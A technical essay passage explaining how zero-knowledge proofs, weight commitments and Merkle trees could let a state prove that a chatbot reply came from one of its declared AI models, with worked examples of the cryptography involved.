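# Zero-knowledge proofs that a running AI model is one of a declared set

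## The claim a state would have to prove

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Over several years, researchers have built such proofs for the outputs of neural networks, first for small image classifiers and by 2026 for language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. States could use them in agreements about AI. A state would publish a list of the models it runs, in a form that keeps the models secret, and would then prove on request that a particular output came from a model on the list. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes "deployment of only whitelisted models" among the things a verification regime could check. The AI company Anthropic released a proof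 system called FlashProve in November 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), suggests it could support regulators who require firms to serve only approved models.

Suppose a state has declared eight models, and a foreign inspector suspects that a ninth, undeclared model wrote a reply given by a chatbot in that state. She has only the prompt and the reply. If she had the weights of all eight models, she could run the prompt through each and compare the results with the reply. *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on speeding up such zero-knowledge proofs, starts from the same idea. But the state will not hand over the weights. Reading the reply closely won't help her much either, because text from a swapped-in model still reads like a competent reply, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable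 inference prototype for MoE models* points out. The state therefore has to find evidence that one of the eight models produces this reply, without revealing the weights.

### Weights, hashes and commitments

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, numbered vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers that training has set. In one forward pass the computer takes the tokens so far, works them through the weights layer by layer, and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software then picks the next token (either the one with the top score or one drawn at random, with higher scores more likely), appends it, and runs another pass, until a stop token or a length limit ends the reply. A short random string, the seed, can supply all the random draws. Fix the weights $W$, the prompt $x$ and the seed $s$, and the reply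 follows:

$$y = F(W, x, s)$$

Here $F$ stands for everything else: the architecture, the rounding, the sampling rule, the stopping rule.

The equation needs arithmetic that gives the same result every time, which ordinary floating-point serving does not. Floating-point results change with the low-level GPU program, the number of requests processed together and the order of the additions, as Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable*, which describes a proof system for language models of about 30 billion parameters. Most proof systems therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step has one correct result.

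A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The same data always give the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Publishing the hash of each model's weights would commit the state to those weights but would not hide them well enough. An inspector who guesses that the state is running Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, can hash the download and compare the result with the published hashes.

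The remedy is to combine the weights $W$ with a secret random string $r$ and publish a commitment $C = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$. A commitment is binding if nobody can find different weights that fit the same $C$, and hiding if $C$ reveals nothing useful about $W$. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes hiding as optional in the commitments that many proof systems use, and some systems, including Sable, leave it out. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 of them could recover every weight.

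With eight commitments, $C_0$ to $C_7$, the state can build a Merkle tree. It hashes each commitment, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash $R$, the root. An inspector who has only $R$ can check that $C_5$ is in the tree if she is given three more hashes, called the Merkle path: the one for $C_4$, the one for the pair $C_6, C_7$, and the one for the group $C_0$ to $C_3$. She hashes $C_5$, then hashes the result with each of these in turn, placing each on the left or right as position 5 requires, and checks that the final hash is $R$. With SHA-256 the path takes up 96 bytes, and a list of a thousand models would need only ten hashes. To pass off an unlisted commitment, the state would have to find two inputs with the same hash. For eight models the inspector could keep the whole list instead, so the tree matters mainly when the list is long or when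 the state wants to hide which entry it is using.

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

Every such proof is based on a relation, a set of pairs $(u, w)$ with a fast test for membership. The statement $u is public, and the prover keeps the witness $w$ secret. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the prover shows that it knows an input on which a public circuit outputs 1, without revealing the input. A proof system for the relation has three properties.

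- **Completeness.** If $(u, w)$ is in the relation, a prover who holds $w$ and follows the protocol makes the verifier accept, either always or with only a negligible chance of failure.
- **Soundness.** If $u$ has no witness at all, no efficient prover, however it behaves, makes the verifier accept with probability above a small bound $\varepsilon$, the soundness error.
- **Zero knowledge.** There is an efficient algorithm, the simulator, which receives a true statement $u$ and no witness, and which produces something that no efficient test can tell apart from what the verifier sees in a real proof.

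The simulator definition means that anything the inspector can work out from the proof, she could also have worked out from a fake she made herself without the weights, so the real proof teaches her nothing about them. The definition does not protect what is in the statement itself. The inspector still sees the prompt and the reply, and with enough of these pairs she could train a copycat model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) raises this risk for published test outputs. The basic definition also does not cover the time the prover takes. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that timing might leak information about the weights and left the problem out of its first version.

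Soundness as just defined is too weak for hidden weights. It excludes only statements that have no witness, and here nearly every statement has one. A model of 400 billion parameters at four bits each occupies 1.6 trillion bits, while a commitment may be 256 bits long. An enormous number of possible weight settings must therefore share any given commitment, and some of those settings will almost certainly produce any given reply. A proof that suitable weights exist therefore gives a verifier almost no assurance, even though nobody can find these other settings.

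The inspector needs knowledge soundness, which means that if a prover succeeds with probability above the permitted error, an efficient algorithm with access to the prover's workings could extract a witness. The state must then hold weights that fit the commitment, and because the commitment is binding, those can only be the weights it committed to. Song (2026) asks for knowledge soundness for a related reason in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint on proofs for commercial chatbots. There, the provider must prove that it holds a record of the computation, not just that a consistent record exists, because existence was trivially true in an earlier design that used a different kind of digest.

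### Turning a dialogue into a document

In their original form, these proofs are interactive. The prover commits to a record of the computation, the inspector sends a random challenge that in effect asks to see a particular part of the record, and the prover responds. They repeat this for many rounds. A false record will almost certainly fail, because the prover has to commit to it before learning where the inspector will look.

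Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 how to do this without a live inspector. The prover computes each challenge itself, as the hash of the public statement and all messages so far. If it alters a message, all later challenges change in ways it could not have predicted, so it still has to commit to each message before it learns the next challenge. The resulting proof is a file. The inspector can check it by recomputing the hashes and verifying the answers, then send it to a colleague in a third country. A transcript of a live exchange would be of little use to that colleague, who would have to trust that the inspector picked the challenges at random.

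A prover working alone has a better chance of cheating because it can retry in private. If a challenge comes out badly, it changes its first message and hashes again, as often as its computers allow. Solberg therefore bounds the cheating prover's chance of success by $Q\varepsilon$, where $Q$ is the number of hashes it can compute and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the interactive version. For Sable, Solberg's analysis gives an $\varepsilon$ of $2^{-103}$, so a state that computed $2^{64}$ hashes would succeed with probability at most $2^{-39}$, or about one in 550 billion. The analysis also treats the hash function as perfectly random, an assumption known as the random oracle model. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* rightly calls this an idealisation, since SHA-256 is a fixed public program.

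### The claim as a relation

The inspector's question about her one reply now has an exact form. The public statement consists of the root $R$ of the declared set, the input $x$, the output $y$ and the seed $s$. The witness consists of the weights $W$, the commitment randomness $r$, the position $i$ in the list and the Merkle path $p$. The pair is in the relation when three conditions hold together:

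$$
\begin{aligned}
C &= \mathrm{Com}(W; r) && \text{(commitment)}\\
\mathrm{Root}(C, i, p) &= R && \text{(membership)}\\
y &= F(W, x, s) && \text{(inference)}
\end{aligned}
$$

$\mathrm{Root}$ hashes up the tree from position $i$. The commitment $C$ can stay hidden because the prover computes it inside the proof. The claim is that the state knows weights whose commitment is on the list, and that those weights turn this prompt and this seed into this reply. This is slightly weaker than what Anthropic set out to build. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page of the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes the company's pledge to make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights", whereas the state's proof would show only that the reply came from one of eight sets.

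Each condition blocks a different trick. Without the commitment condition, the state could satisfy the membership condition with $C_5$ and its path from the public list, then run the ninth model to get the reply, because nothing would connect $C_5$ to the model that ran. *Artemis* (2024), a paper on proving this connection more efficiently, explains that whenever the model is hidden, the verifier does not know which one the prover used, so the proof has to establish that the model in the computation is the model in the commitment.

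Without the membership condition, the proof would show only that the reply came from some committed model, possibly one the state committed to that morning and never declared. An auditor checking a single model doesn't need a Merkle tree. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that has to show that its credit scores come from "the declared, approved model". The commitment to that model is a public input to the proof, so the auditor can match it against the specification on file. (The paper does use a Merkle root, but for the approved input data.) The auditor can't do this when a state has eight models and won't name the one it used.

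Without the inference condition, all that remains is a proof that the state knows one of its own models, which nobody doubted.

The conditions also assume that the state could not choose the public values to suit itself. This assumption can fail in a different way for each value.

A state that could secretly alter a table inside $F$ could alter the replies. Solberg's verifier therefore takes a digest of every constant outside the weights from a registry, never from the server. A state's declaration would need to include the same kind of digest, published with $R$.

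The input $x$ has to be everything the model read, including any system prompt the operator put before the user's words. If the state could add a prefix that the inspector never sees, it could have the ninth model write a reply, give that reply to model 5 with a hidden instruction to copy it word for word, and then truthfully prove that model 5 produced the text. Solberg's client rejects any proof over a sequence with a hidden prefix because it proves a different statement. Song allows hidden prompts if the provider has committed to them beforehand.

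When the service samples, a state that can choose the seed $s$ after the fact can search for one that makes a declared model give the reply in question. If the declared model would give that reply 5% of the time, the search takes about twenty tries. For a reply of several hundred tokens, the search is usually impractical, provided $s$ is a short seed. A state that could choose every random draw separately could make the model produce any reply whose tokens all have nonzero probability. Solberg derives the seed by hashing a random number from the client together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. In the inspector's case, $R$ would have to replace the weight commitment if the state wants to conceal which model it used. If she took the reply from another user's conversation, she would also need that user's random number. FlashProve needs no sampling seed because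 it proves only deterministic decoding, as Infobae reports, so a reply drawn by random sampling may fall outside what it proves.

### Hard cases

Suppose the ninth model wrote the reply "Yes", and model 5 would have answered "Yes" as well. The state can still prove its claim, and the claim is true, because it concerns what the declared weights produce from the prompt, not which model wrote this particular reply. Song acknowledges that the statement is about possession of a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". Song sees little harm in this, because a provider saves nothing by recomputing the record afterwards, which costs at least as much as honest inference.

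That is a good answer for a customer worried about being sold a cheaper model, but it works less well for an inspector, because a state with a secret model has motives other than saving money. The loophole shrinks as replies get longer. If two models choose the same token 90% of the time, and we treat the positions as independent (a simplification), they agree on a whole 100-token reply about three times in 100,000. An accepted proof is therefore decent evidence against a ninth model when the answer is long and specific, at least where $x$ and $s$ are beyond the state's control, but it is hardly any evidence when the answer is one word.

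Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving, is a benign version of the same situation. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. When the check is exact, the large model could have written the final text alone, and Song accepts the text as legitimate even if the provider runs the check afterward.

Suppose the inspector arrives in June with a reply from March, and the state has not yet proved anything about it. The relation contains no date, so a proof made in June is as good as one made in March. South and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call "predict, then prove": the service answers at once and records the inputs to the proof, which takes little computation, then does the heavy computation of generating the proof later. They also describe challenges in which an auditor presents an input and an output and demands a proof. A provider fails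 the challenge if it can't produce a proof with the matching weight hash.

This works for the state's claim as long as $R$ is the root that was in force in March. If the state may use the June root, it can add the ninth model to the list in April and then prove that the March reply came from a declared model. The inspector therefore needs dated roots that she has stored herself. The state has to keep the weights, the commitment randomness, the full input and the seed for as long as the inspector may ask for a proof. If no proof arrives, she cannot be sure why. Song points out that a model served in floating point drifts from its integer version on long sequences and at near-ties between tokens, which leaves an honest provider unable to prove a reply it gave.

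Replay is a smaller worry: a service could answer a repeated question with a stored answer and its old proof. Song blocks this by having the client include a fresh random number in every request. Solberg considers replay harmless when decoding is deterministic, because the model would have given the same answer again. That seems right for the question of which model wrote the reply.

The last case is a service that sends easy questions to a small declared model and hard questions to a large one. Song lists routing to a cheaper model as a common way of cheating, because the customer in that setting is paying for a named model. The state has promised only that every reply comes from a model on its list, so it may route whole replies to either one. If the model's position $i$ on the list is hidden, the inspector doesn't even learn which model answered a prompt.

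Routing in the middle of a reply is a different matter. If one declared model writes the opening paragraph and another continues, there is generally no single $W$ for which $y = F(W, x, s)$, and the state cannot prove the claim although every token came from a declared model. It could split the reply as $y = y_1 \| y_2$ and prove two statements,

$$y_1 = F(W_a, x, s_1), \qquad y_2 = F(W_b, x \| y_1, s_2),$$

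but $F$ would then have to let a model stop in mid-reply. That costs something. Solberg put the stopping rule into the relation precisely because, without it, every beginning of a valid reply would also count as valid, and a server could cut its answers short unnoticed. The same goes for a service in which one model rewrites the user's prompt before another answers it: the rewriting needs a proof of its own. As for the router, it is often a small neural network itself, but it writes no part of the reply, so the claim never touches it.

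### What the claim does not assert

Like a serial number, the proof identifies model 5 without showing whether it is safe or stays below some limit on capability. If somebody has tested the model behind $C_5$, the proof shows that the results apply to the model that produced this reply. *zkComposer* makes the converse point that such guarantees lapse when a provider substitutes another model. The tests themselves, and any assurance about what the commitment contains, have to come from somewhere else. Solberg can let anyone recompute a registry entry from published weights, but when the weights are secret, the inspector has only the state's word on what kind of model is behind each of the eight entries. Similarly, the auditor in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* has to work through the rest of a regulatory checklist after accepting the proof.

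The claim also covers only one reply. South and colleagues note that a successful challenge guarantees only the inference challenged, not any earlier one, though random challenges give a statistical assurance about the rest. The inspector's fear of a ninth model is really about replies she has never seen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls monitoring deployed models difficult for this reason, since the monitor has to know about all the inference.

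The relation also does not refer to any chip, building or time. The state could run the model in one data centre, make the proof in another, and keep a third that appears in no statement. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a different kind of evidence, captured inside the data centre, that can attribute each forward pass to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. The inspector cannot infer from an accepted proof how much computation went into the reply either, because *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) found that a valid proof about hidden weights does not show that the model is as large as declared.

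## Committing to weights without showing them

A state could satisfy the condition $C = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$ with an ordinary hash by appending the secret string $r$ to the weight file and publishing the SHA-256 hash of the result. This would be enough to identify the model, because an auditor who later received the file and $r$ could rerun the hash and confirm the match.

If the state wants to keep the file to itself, it has to prove that the weights in its computation hash to $C$, which means proving every step of the hash as well as every step of the model. A processor can compute a hash quickly, but describing the computation takes many equations. Solberg built a proof circuit for BLAKE3, a fast modern hash function, and measured 2.8 microseconds of proving time per 64-byte block. A model with 32 billion one-byte weights fills half a billion blocks, so at that rate the hash alone would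 take about 23 minutes to prove. Sable proves a whole 4,096-token sequence through a model of that size in 92.5 seconds. Hashing the file in pieces, as a Merkle tree, would make it quick to prove one weight, but would help little here because a forward pass uses billions of them.

Proof systems therefore use a commitment with more structure. The inference proof reduces a claim about billions of multiplications to a claim about a single number, which depends on all the weights in a table and on a random point that the prover could not predict. The state then only has to provide a proof, called an opening, that this number is correct for the weights committed to in $C$.

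### A table of weights as a polynomial

Take a table $f$ with $2^n$ entries, padded with zeros if necessary, and label each entry with $n$ bits. The multilinear extension of $f$ is the only polynomial that agrees with the table at every label and in which no variable appears with a power above one. Its value at a point $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ is

$$\tilde f(z) = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} f(x) \prod_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(z_j x_j + (1 - z_j)(1 - x_j)\bigr).$$

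When $z$ is a label, the product equals 1 for the entry with that label and 0 for all the others, so the formula returns that entry. At any other point, it returns a weighted sum of all the entries in the table.

Suppose a tiny model has four weights, $f(0,0)=3$, $f(0,1)=5$, $f(1,0)=2$ and $f(1,1)=7$. The formula gives

$$\tilde f(z_1, z_2) = 3 - z_1 + 2z_2 + 3z_1z_2.$$

At the point $(4, 6)$ this is $3 - 4 + 12 + 72 = 83$. Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division. Modulo 97, the value is still 83. If the state secretly changes the last weight from 7 to 8, the value at $(4, 6)$ becomes 107, which leaves a remainder of 10, and the inspector notices. She would miss the change only if one of the two coordinates happened to be 0, which has about a 2% chance with a prime this small.

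The extensions of two different tables agree at a random point with probability at most $n$ divided by the number of values each coordinate can take. A table of 400 billion weights needs $n = 39$. Sable works modulo the prime $2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$ but draws the random coordinates for its main checks from a larger number system with about $2^{124}$ elements, so the chance that two extensions agree is below $2^{-118}$. The extension's value at one random point is therefore enough to tell two tables apart, provided the state has fixed its table before it learns the point.

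### Commitments from elliptic curves

An elliptic curve provides a large set of points that anyone can add together, or multiply by a whole number through repeated addition. In Torben Pedersen's scheme of 1991, extended to lists of numbers, everyone agrees on public points $G_1, \dots, G_m$ and $H$ among which nobody knows any relation. The commitment to the weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ is a single point:

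$$C = w_1 G_1 + \dots + w_m G_m + rH.$$

The random multiple of $H$ makes $C$ a uniformly random point whatever the weights are, so the commitment hides them perfectly. It is binding because two different lists with the same $C$ would reveal a relation among the public points, and finding one is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty much of today's cryptography relies on. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two lists.

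Hyrax, a proof system that Riad Wahby and colleagues published in 2018, uses this last property to open a table at a point. The state arranges the weights in a square and commits to each row separately. For the four weights above, $C_1$ would commit to the row $(3, 5)$ and $C_2$ to the row $(2, 7)$. To learn the value at $(4, 6)$, the inspector computes $-3C_1 + 4C_2$, with multipliers $1 - 4$ and $4$. By the addition property, the result is a commitment to the row $(-1, 13)$, which she has not seen. The state then proves in zero knowledge that the entries of this hidden row, multiplied by $1 - 6$ and $6$ respectively, add up to 83.

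Arranged in a square, 400 billion weights fill about 633,000 rows, so with one 32-byte point per row the commitment would take up roughly 20 megabytes. The state can open the same commitment as often as it likes, drawing fresh randomness for the zero-knowledge step each time. The drawback is that arithmetic is slow, because the prime has to match the size of the curve, typically around 255 bits, even if the weights have only four bits each. Solberg notes that two earlier provers for language models, zkLLM and zkGPT, work with numbers of that size. A large quantum computer would also break the commitment's binding property.

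### Commitments from hashes

The alternative needs only a hash function and allows much smaller primes (31 bits in Sable and 64 bits in FlashProve). It keeps the Merkle tree but encodes the weights before hashing them. The same four weights, modulo 97, show how it works.

1. The state reads the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, $3 + 5X + 2X^2 + 7X^3$, and evaluates it at eight points, the successive powers of 33 (modulo 97, the eighth power of 33 is 1). It gets 17, 56, 54, 37, 90, 38, 45 and 75. This longer list is a Reed–Solomon codeword. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than three points, so changing even one weight changes at least five of the eight values.
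2. It puts the eight values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root as the commitment.
3. To open the commitment, it folds the codeword to half its length with a random number $z$ from the inspector. The fold combines the values $a$ and $b$ at two opposite points $\omega$ and $-\omega$ into one,
$$\frac{a+b}{2} + z\left(\frac{a-b}{2\omega} - \frac{a+b}{2}\right).$$
With $z = 6$, the values 17 and 90 at the points 1 and $-1$ become 47. The four folded values form a codeword again, for the weights 15 and 32, which are $-5$ times $(3, 2)$ plus $6$ times $(5, 7)$. The state commits to this shorter codeword in a second tree, receives the next random number, 4, and folds again. Now only one weight is left, 83, which is $\tilde f(4, 6)$.
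4. The inspector picks places at random, and the state reveals the values there with their Merkle paths. She sees 17 and 90, computes 47 herself, and checks that the second tree has 47 in the matching place.

Step 4 is the proximity test. If the first tree held arbitrary numbers, or if the state had folded wrongly, many places would fail the test. Sable checks 153 places in every column of weights. As a rough guide, if 30% of the places were bad, all 153 checks would miss them with probability $0.7^{153}$, or about $2^{-79}$. In practice the folding numbers have to be fresh, so they can't be the coordinates at which the inference proof needs its value. The BaseFold method that Solberg uses runs a second protocol alongside the folding to carry the value from one point to the other.

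Such a test can miss a few damaged places, so it shows only that the committed list is close to a codeword. This is usually harmless. With the encoding above, which doubles the length, at most one codeword can differ from the list in fewer than a quarter of its places. Song therefore defines a model's weights as the unique decoding of the commitment, so even a slightly damaged commitment stands for exactly one set of weights.

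### How openings leak weights

The values revealed in step 4 are computed directly from the weights. In the toy example, any four of the eight values give four linear equations in the four unknown weights, which basic algebra can solve. One proof reveals only a few values, but the next reveals more because it opens the same codeword at other random places.

Solberg's estimate that about 19,000 Sable proofs would give away every weight follows from this. A column of $2^{23}$ weights has a codeword of $2^{24}$ values, stored four to a leaf in $2^{22}$ leaves, and any half of the values determine the column. Each proof opens 153 random leaves, so after $T$ proofs an observer who has kept them all expects to hold a fraction

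$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

of the leaves. The fraction reaches one half at $T = 2^{22} \ln 2 / 153 \approx 19{,}000$. A service that published one proof every second would give away its model in a little over five hours. Solberg offers Sable for open-weight models only, where there is nothing left to leak. The planned remedy is an outer zero-knowledge proof that the Sable verifier would have accepted, so that the inspector never sees the opened values. Checking a 4,096-token proof takes 4.2 million BLAKE3 steps, which at 2.8 microseconds each would add about 12 seconds of proving for the hashing, but Solberg has built only the first components of this layer.

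A common way to make the codeword itself safe to open is to include random numbers in what is encoded. If the state encodes two random coefficients along with the four weights, any two values of the codeword are uniformly random and reveal nothing about the weights, but a third reveals some information. Each opening uses up some of the randomness, so only a limited number of values can be opened safely.

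FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), seems to have a limit of this kind. According to Solberg, its commitment hides the weights but can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which is consistent with Infobae's report that the provider has to repeat the setup after 16 million. The limit protects the state's secret and doesn't affect whether a false proof could pass, so the inspector has little reason to enforce it.

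How soon the state would reach the limit depends on how much it has to prove. At FlashProve's measured speed of about 110 tokens per second, a single H100 GPU would take nearly five years to prove 16.5 million requests of 1,024 tokens. A thousand GPUs working from one commitment would take under two days. If an inspector challenged a few thousand replies a year, the state wouldn't come near the limit, but if a treaty required a proof for every reply, a large provider would have to renew its commitments constantly. Each renewal puts a new value on the declared list for the same model, and somebody then has to check that the model hasn't changed.

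Song claims that FlashProve-Next removes the limit by keeping the opened columns of the codeword inside the zero-knowledge proof. The prover shows that it knows values with valid Merkle paths to the published commitment, and the verifier sees neither the values nor the paths. Because the openings leak nothing, they can be repeated without limit. The prover must again prove hash computations, which took too much computation to do for the whole file, but only for the blocks of weights that a given proof samples. The design is plausible, but there is little evidence that it works at scale. Song, an independent researcher working alone, reports a setup proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A test with a 30-billion-parameter model used public blocks of weights, so it did not test the hidden openings at that size.

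Infobae reports that FlashProve hides a model's weights but leaves its architecture visible, so an inspector would learn how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Song wants to hide these details too, but puts off hiding which of several architectures a model uses.

### What a commitment costs to make

Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and that a client downloads a commitment of 6.5 megabytes. The four-bit weights occupy about 200 gigabytes, some 30,000 times as much. A state with eight models of this size could commit to all eight, one after another, in a little over five hours.

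Sable's commitment is only 32 bytes because Solberg hashes the tops of all the Merkle trees together. A state could likewise hash FlashProve's 6.5-megabyte commitment, put the hash in its declared list, and give an inspector the full commitment when needed. Setup therefore takes few resources compared with training a model. A setup proof, which shows that the commitment is well formed, can be considerably larger. Song's proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model has 8.67 billion cells (entries in the table of numbers that the prover must prove consistent), or about 14 per weight.

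### Tying the commitment to the file an auditor examined

Suppose an auditor has spent a month testing one of the eight models in a secure room and has recorded the hash of its weight file. She wants to know whether $C_5$ is a commitment to that model. The committed numbers differ from those in the file. For Sable, a conversion program turns 16-bit floating-point weights into whole numbers from $-127$ to $127$, merges the scaling factors of the normalisation steps into neighbouring matrices, and applies a random rotation that mixes the matrices' entries together, so she can't pick a weight from the file and look for it in the table.

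If the weights are open, she can run Solberg's public conversion program on the file herself, encode the output, build the trees and compare the result with $C_5$. This works only if two different computers produce exactly the same bits. For the lookup tables that replace functions such as the exponential, Solberg therefore uses 60-digit arithmetic to recompute every entry that falls very close to a rounding boundary.

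She also has to check the constants outside the commitment. Sable stores each column of weights as whole numbers with a shared exponent, which sets the power of two that scales the column. The exponents are among the constants covered by the separate published digest, so raising one by 1 doubles every weight in its column without changing $C_5$. The conversion can also have more stages. According to Infobae, FlashProve's test used an integer version of a third party's four-bit release of Meta's model, so an auditor who had examined Meta's original would also need to retrace the third party's compression.

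When the weights are secret, she has neither the file nor the randomness $r$, so a state could commit to a different model from the one she tested, or to numbers that are not valid weights. Solberg's soundness theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between $-127$ and $127$. With weights in that range, the longest sums in Sable's linear layers, which have $2^{15}$ terms, stay below $2^{29}$, safely under the prime. Larger weights could push a sum past the prime so that it wraps around, and an equation could then hold modulo the prime even if the answer were wrong in ordinary arithmetic. For secret weights, Solberg proposes proving once per model release that every weight is in range.

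A range proof shows that the commitment contains possible weights, but not that they are the weights the auditor tested. To show that, the setup proof would have to establish in zero knowledge that the state knows a file with the hash she recorded, and that the agreed program converts this file into the numbers committed to in $C_5$. Proving the hash is tolerable here because the state does it once per model, not once per reply. A 16-bit file for a model of 400 billion parameters is about 800 gigabytes, and at Solberg's rate for BLAKE3, proving its hash would take just under ten hours on one GPU. Proving the conversion would take additional time.

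The two sides could also do the conversion under supervision. The auditor would watch as a computer that both sides trust reads the file, checks its hash, runs the conversion, draws $r$ and prints the commitment. The state would keep $r$ and wipe the machine, and the auditor would leave with $C_5$. This avoids a proof that takes a lot of computation, but it relies entirely on that computer. If the state has tampered with it, the printed commitment could belong to any model, and no later proof would reveal the switch.

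An opening can simplify the supervised check. The state publishes $C_5$ before the auditor draws a random point $z$. Her program, running in the secure room, converts the file and evaluates the table at $z$, and the state opens $C_5$ at the same point. If the two values agree, the tables are the same, except with the tiny probability worked out above. She never needs $r$ and takes away only one number, but she still has to trust the machine that runs her program. The same method would help with FlashProve's renewals, because a state could open the old and new commitments at one random point and show that the values match without calling the auditor back.

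Song's design avoids converting the weights to integers by committing to the raw bits that the service loads, together with their number formats. An auditor who tested those exact bits would only have to check the encoding. But providers often serve a compressed version of the model they trained. If the auditor tested the uncompressed version, the commitment is still to a file she has never examined.

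## Proving that an output came from committed weights

The commitment $C_5$ fixes the weights, but the state still has to prove the inference condition, $y = F(W, x, s)$. The state runs the model, records the intermediate values, and proves that each follows from earlier values and the committed weights. Nearly all of this work is in the model's layers. Qwen2.5-32B, the main test case for Solberg's Sable, has 64 layers.

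For every token, the model passes a vector of 5,120 numbers from layer to layer, and each layer changes the vector twice. The first change comes from attention. The layer rescales the vector to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of this token and all earlier ones, then averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. It multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the vector. The second change comes from a feed-forward network. The layer normalises the vector again, multiplies it by two wide matrices, applies a nonlinear activation function to one product, and multiplies the result by the other product entry by entry. It then uses a last matrix to reduce the result to 5,120 numbers and adds them to the vector. After the final layer, the model multiplies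 the vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The state can prove the whole reply at once, even though the model wrote it one token at a time. A token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so running the model once over the prompt and the finished reply gives the same scores at every position as the original generation did. Solberg proves this single pass and the choice of each token. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also certify the finished sequence in *DeepProve*. They write that proving the generation itself would require either a circuit whose size grows with the square of the sequence length or a computationally heavy model of computer memory.

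### Multiplying matrices

Suppose the vectors of two tokens have two numbers each and form the rows of $A$, while $B$ is a weight matrix. The state claims that their product is $C$:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad
C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, lets the inspector check this without multiplying the matrices. She picks a random point, say $(2, 3)$, and works out the multilinear extension of $C$ there:

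$$\tilde C(2,3) = 19\cdot 2 - 22\cdot 3 - 43\cdot 4 + 50\cdot 6 = 100.$$

Each entry of $C$ is a sum over an inner index $k$, which runs along the rows of $A$ and down the columns of $B$. The extension has the same form:

$$\tilde C(2,3)=\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}\tilde A(2,k)\,\tilde B(k,3) = 5\cdot 8+6\cdot 10.$$

The 5 and 6 are $-1$ times the first row of $A$ plus 2 times the second row. The 8 and 10 are $-2$ times the first column of $B$ plus 3 times the second column.

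1. The state replaces $k$ with a variable $X$. The line $5+X$ goes through 5 and 6, and the line $8+2X$ goes through 8 and 10. The state sends their product, $g(X) = (5+X)(8+2X) = 40+18X+2X^2$.
2. The inspector checks that $g(0)+g(1) = 40+60 = 100$.
3. She picks a random challenge, $X=4$, and computes $g(4)=144$.
4. The state sends the values of the two lines at 4, which are 9 and 16, and she checks that $9\cdot 16=144$.

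This leaves two numbers to check. The 16 is $\tilde B(4,3)$, a value of the weight table's extension, so the state opens it from the commitment. The 9 is $\tilde A(2,4)$, which depends on vectors from an earlier step of the model, so the proof of that step has to cover it.

Suppose the state changes the last entry of $C$ from 50 to 51. The claimed value at $(2,3)$ becomes 106, and the honest $g$ fails because its two values add up to 100. The state could instead send $43+18X+2X^2$, which gives $43+63=106$. But at $X=4$ this polynomial equals 147, not the required $9\cdot16=144$. The commitment prevents the state from lying about the 16, and lying about the 9 would mean making a false claim about the previous step, which would be tested in the same way.

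A false polynomial of degree two can agree with the true one at two values of $X$ at most. If the arithmetic is modulo 97, a false polynomial from the state goes undetected about 2% of the time. Real matrices need more rounds, because an inner index that runs over 5,120 numbers has 13 bits and each bit takes one round with its own polynomial. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most 26 divided by the number of possible challenges. With Sable's 31-bit prime, that bound would be one in 82 million, far too high for a prover that can retry in private. Sable therefore draws these challenges from its larger number system of about $2^{124}$ elements, which lowers the bound to about $2^{-119}$.

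Sumcheck saves no work on a two-by-two matrix. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, multiplying the vectors of 4,096 tokens by one of the wide feed-forward matrices takes 580 billion multiplications, while the sumcheck prover's extra work grows with the number of entries in the two matrices being multiplied, about 163 million in total. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a prover designed for matrix products can run a fraction of a percent slower than the multiplication itself, whereas one that treats the product as a generic circuit runs many times slower. Matrix products make up most of a language model's computation, but Solberg attributes almost all of Sable's proving work to commitments, lookups and the equations for individual numbers.

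### Looking up what algebra cannot express

Proof systems work with addition and multiplication. A transformer also needs exponentials, square roots, divisions and activation functions, which are awkward to build from those two operations. A prover can instead list a function's inputs and outputs in a public table, then prove that every pair it used is in the table.

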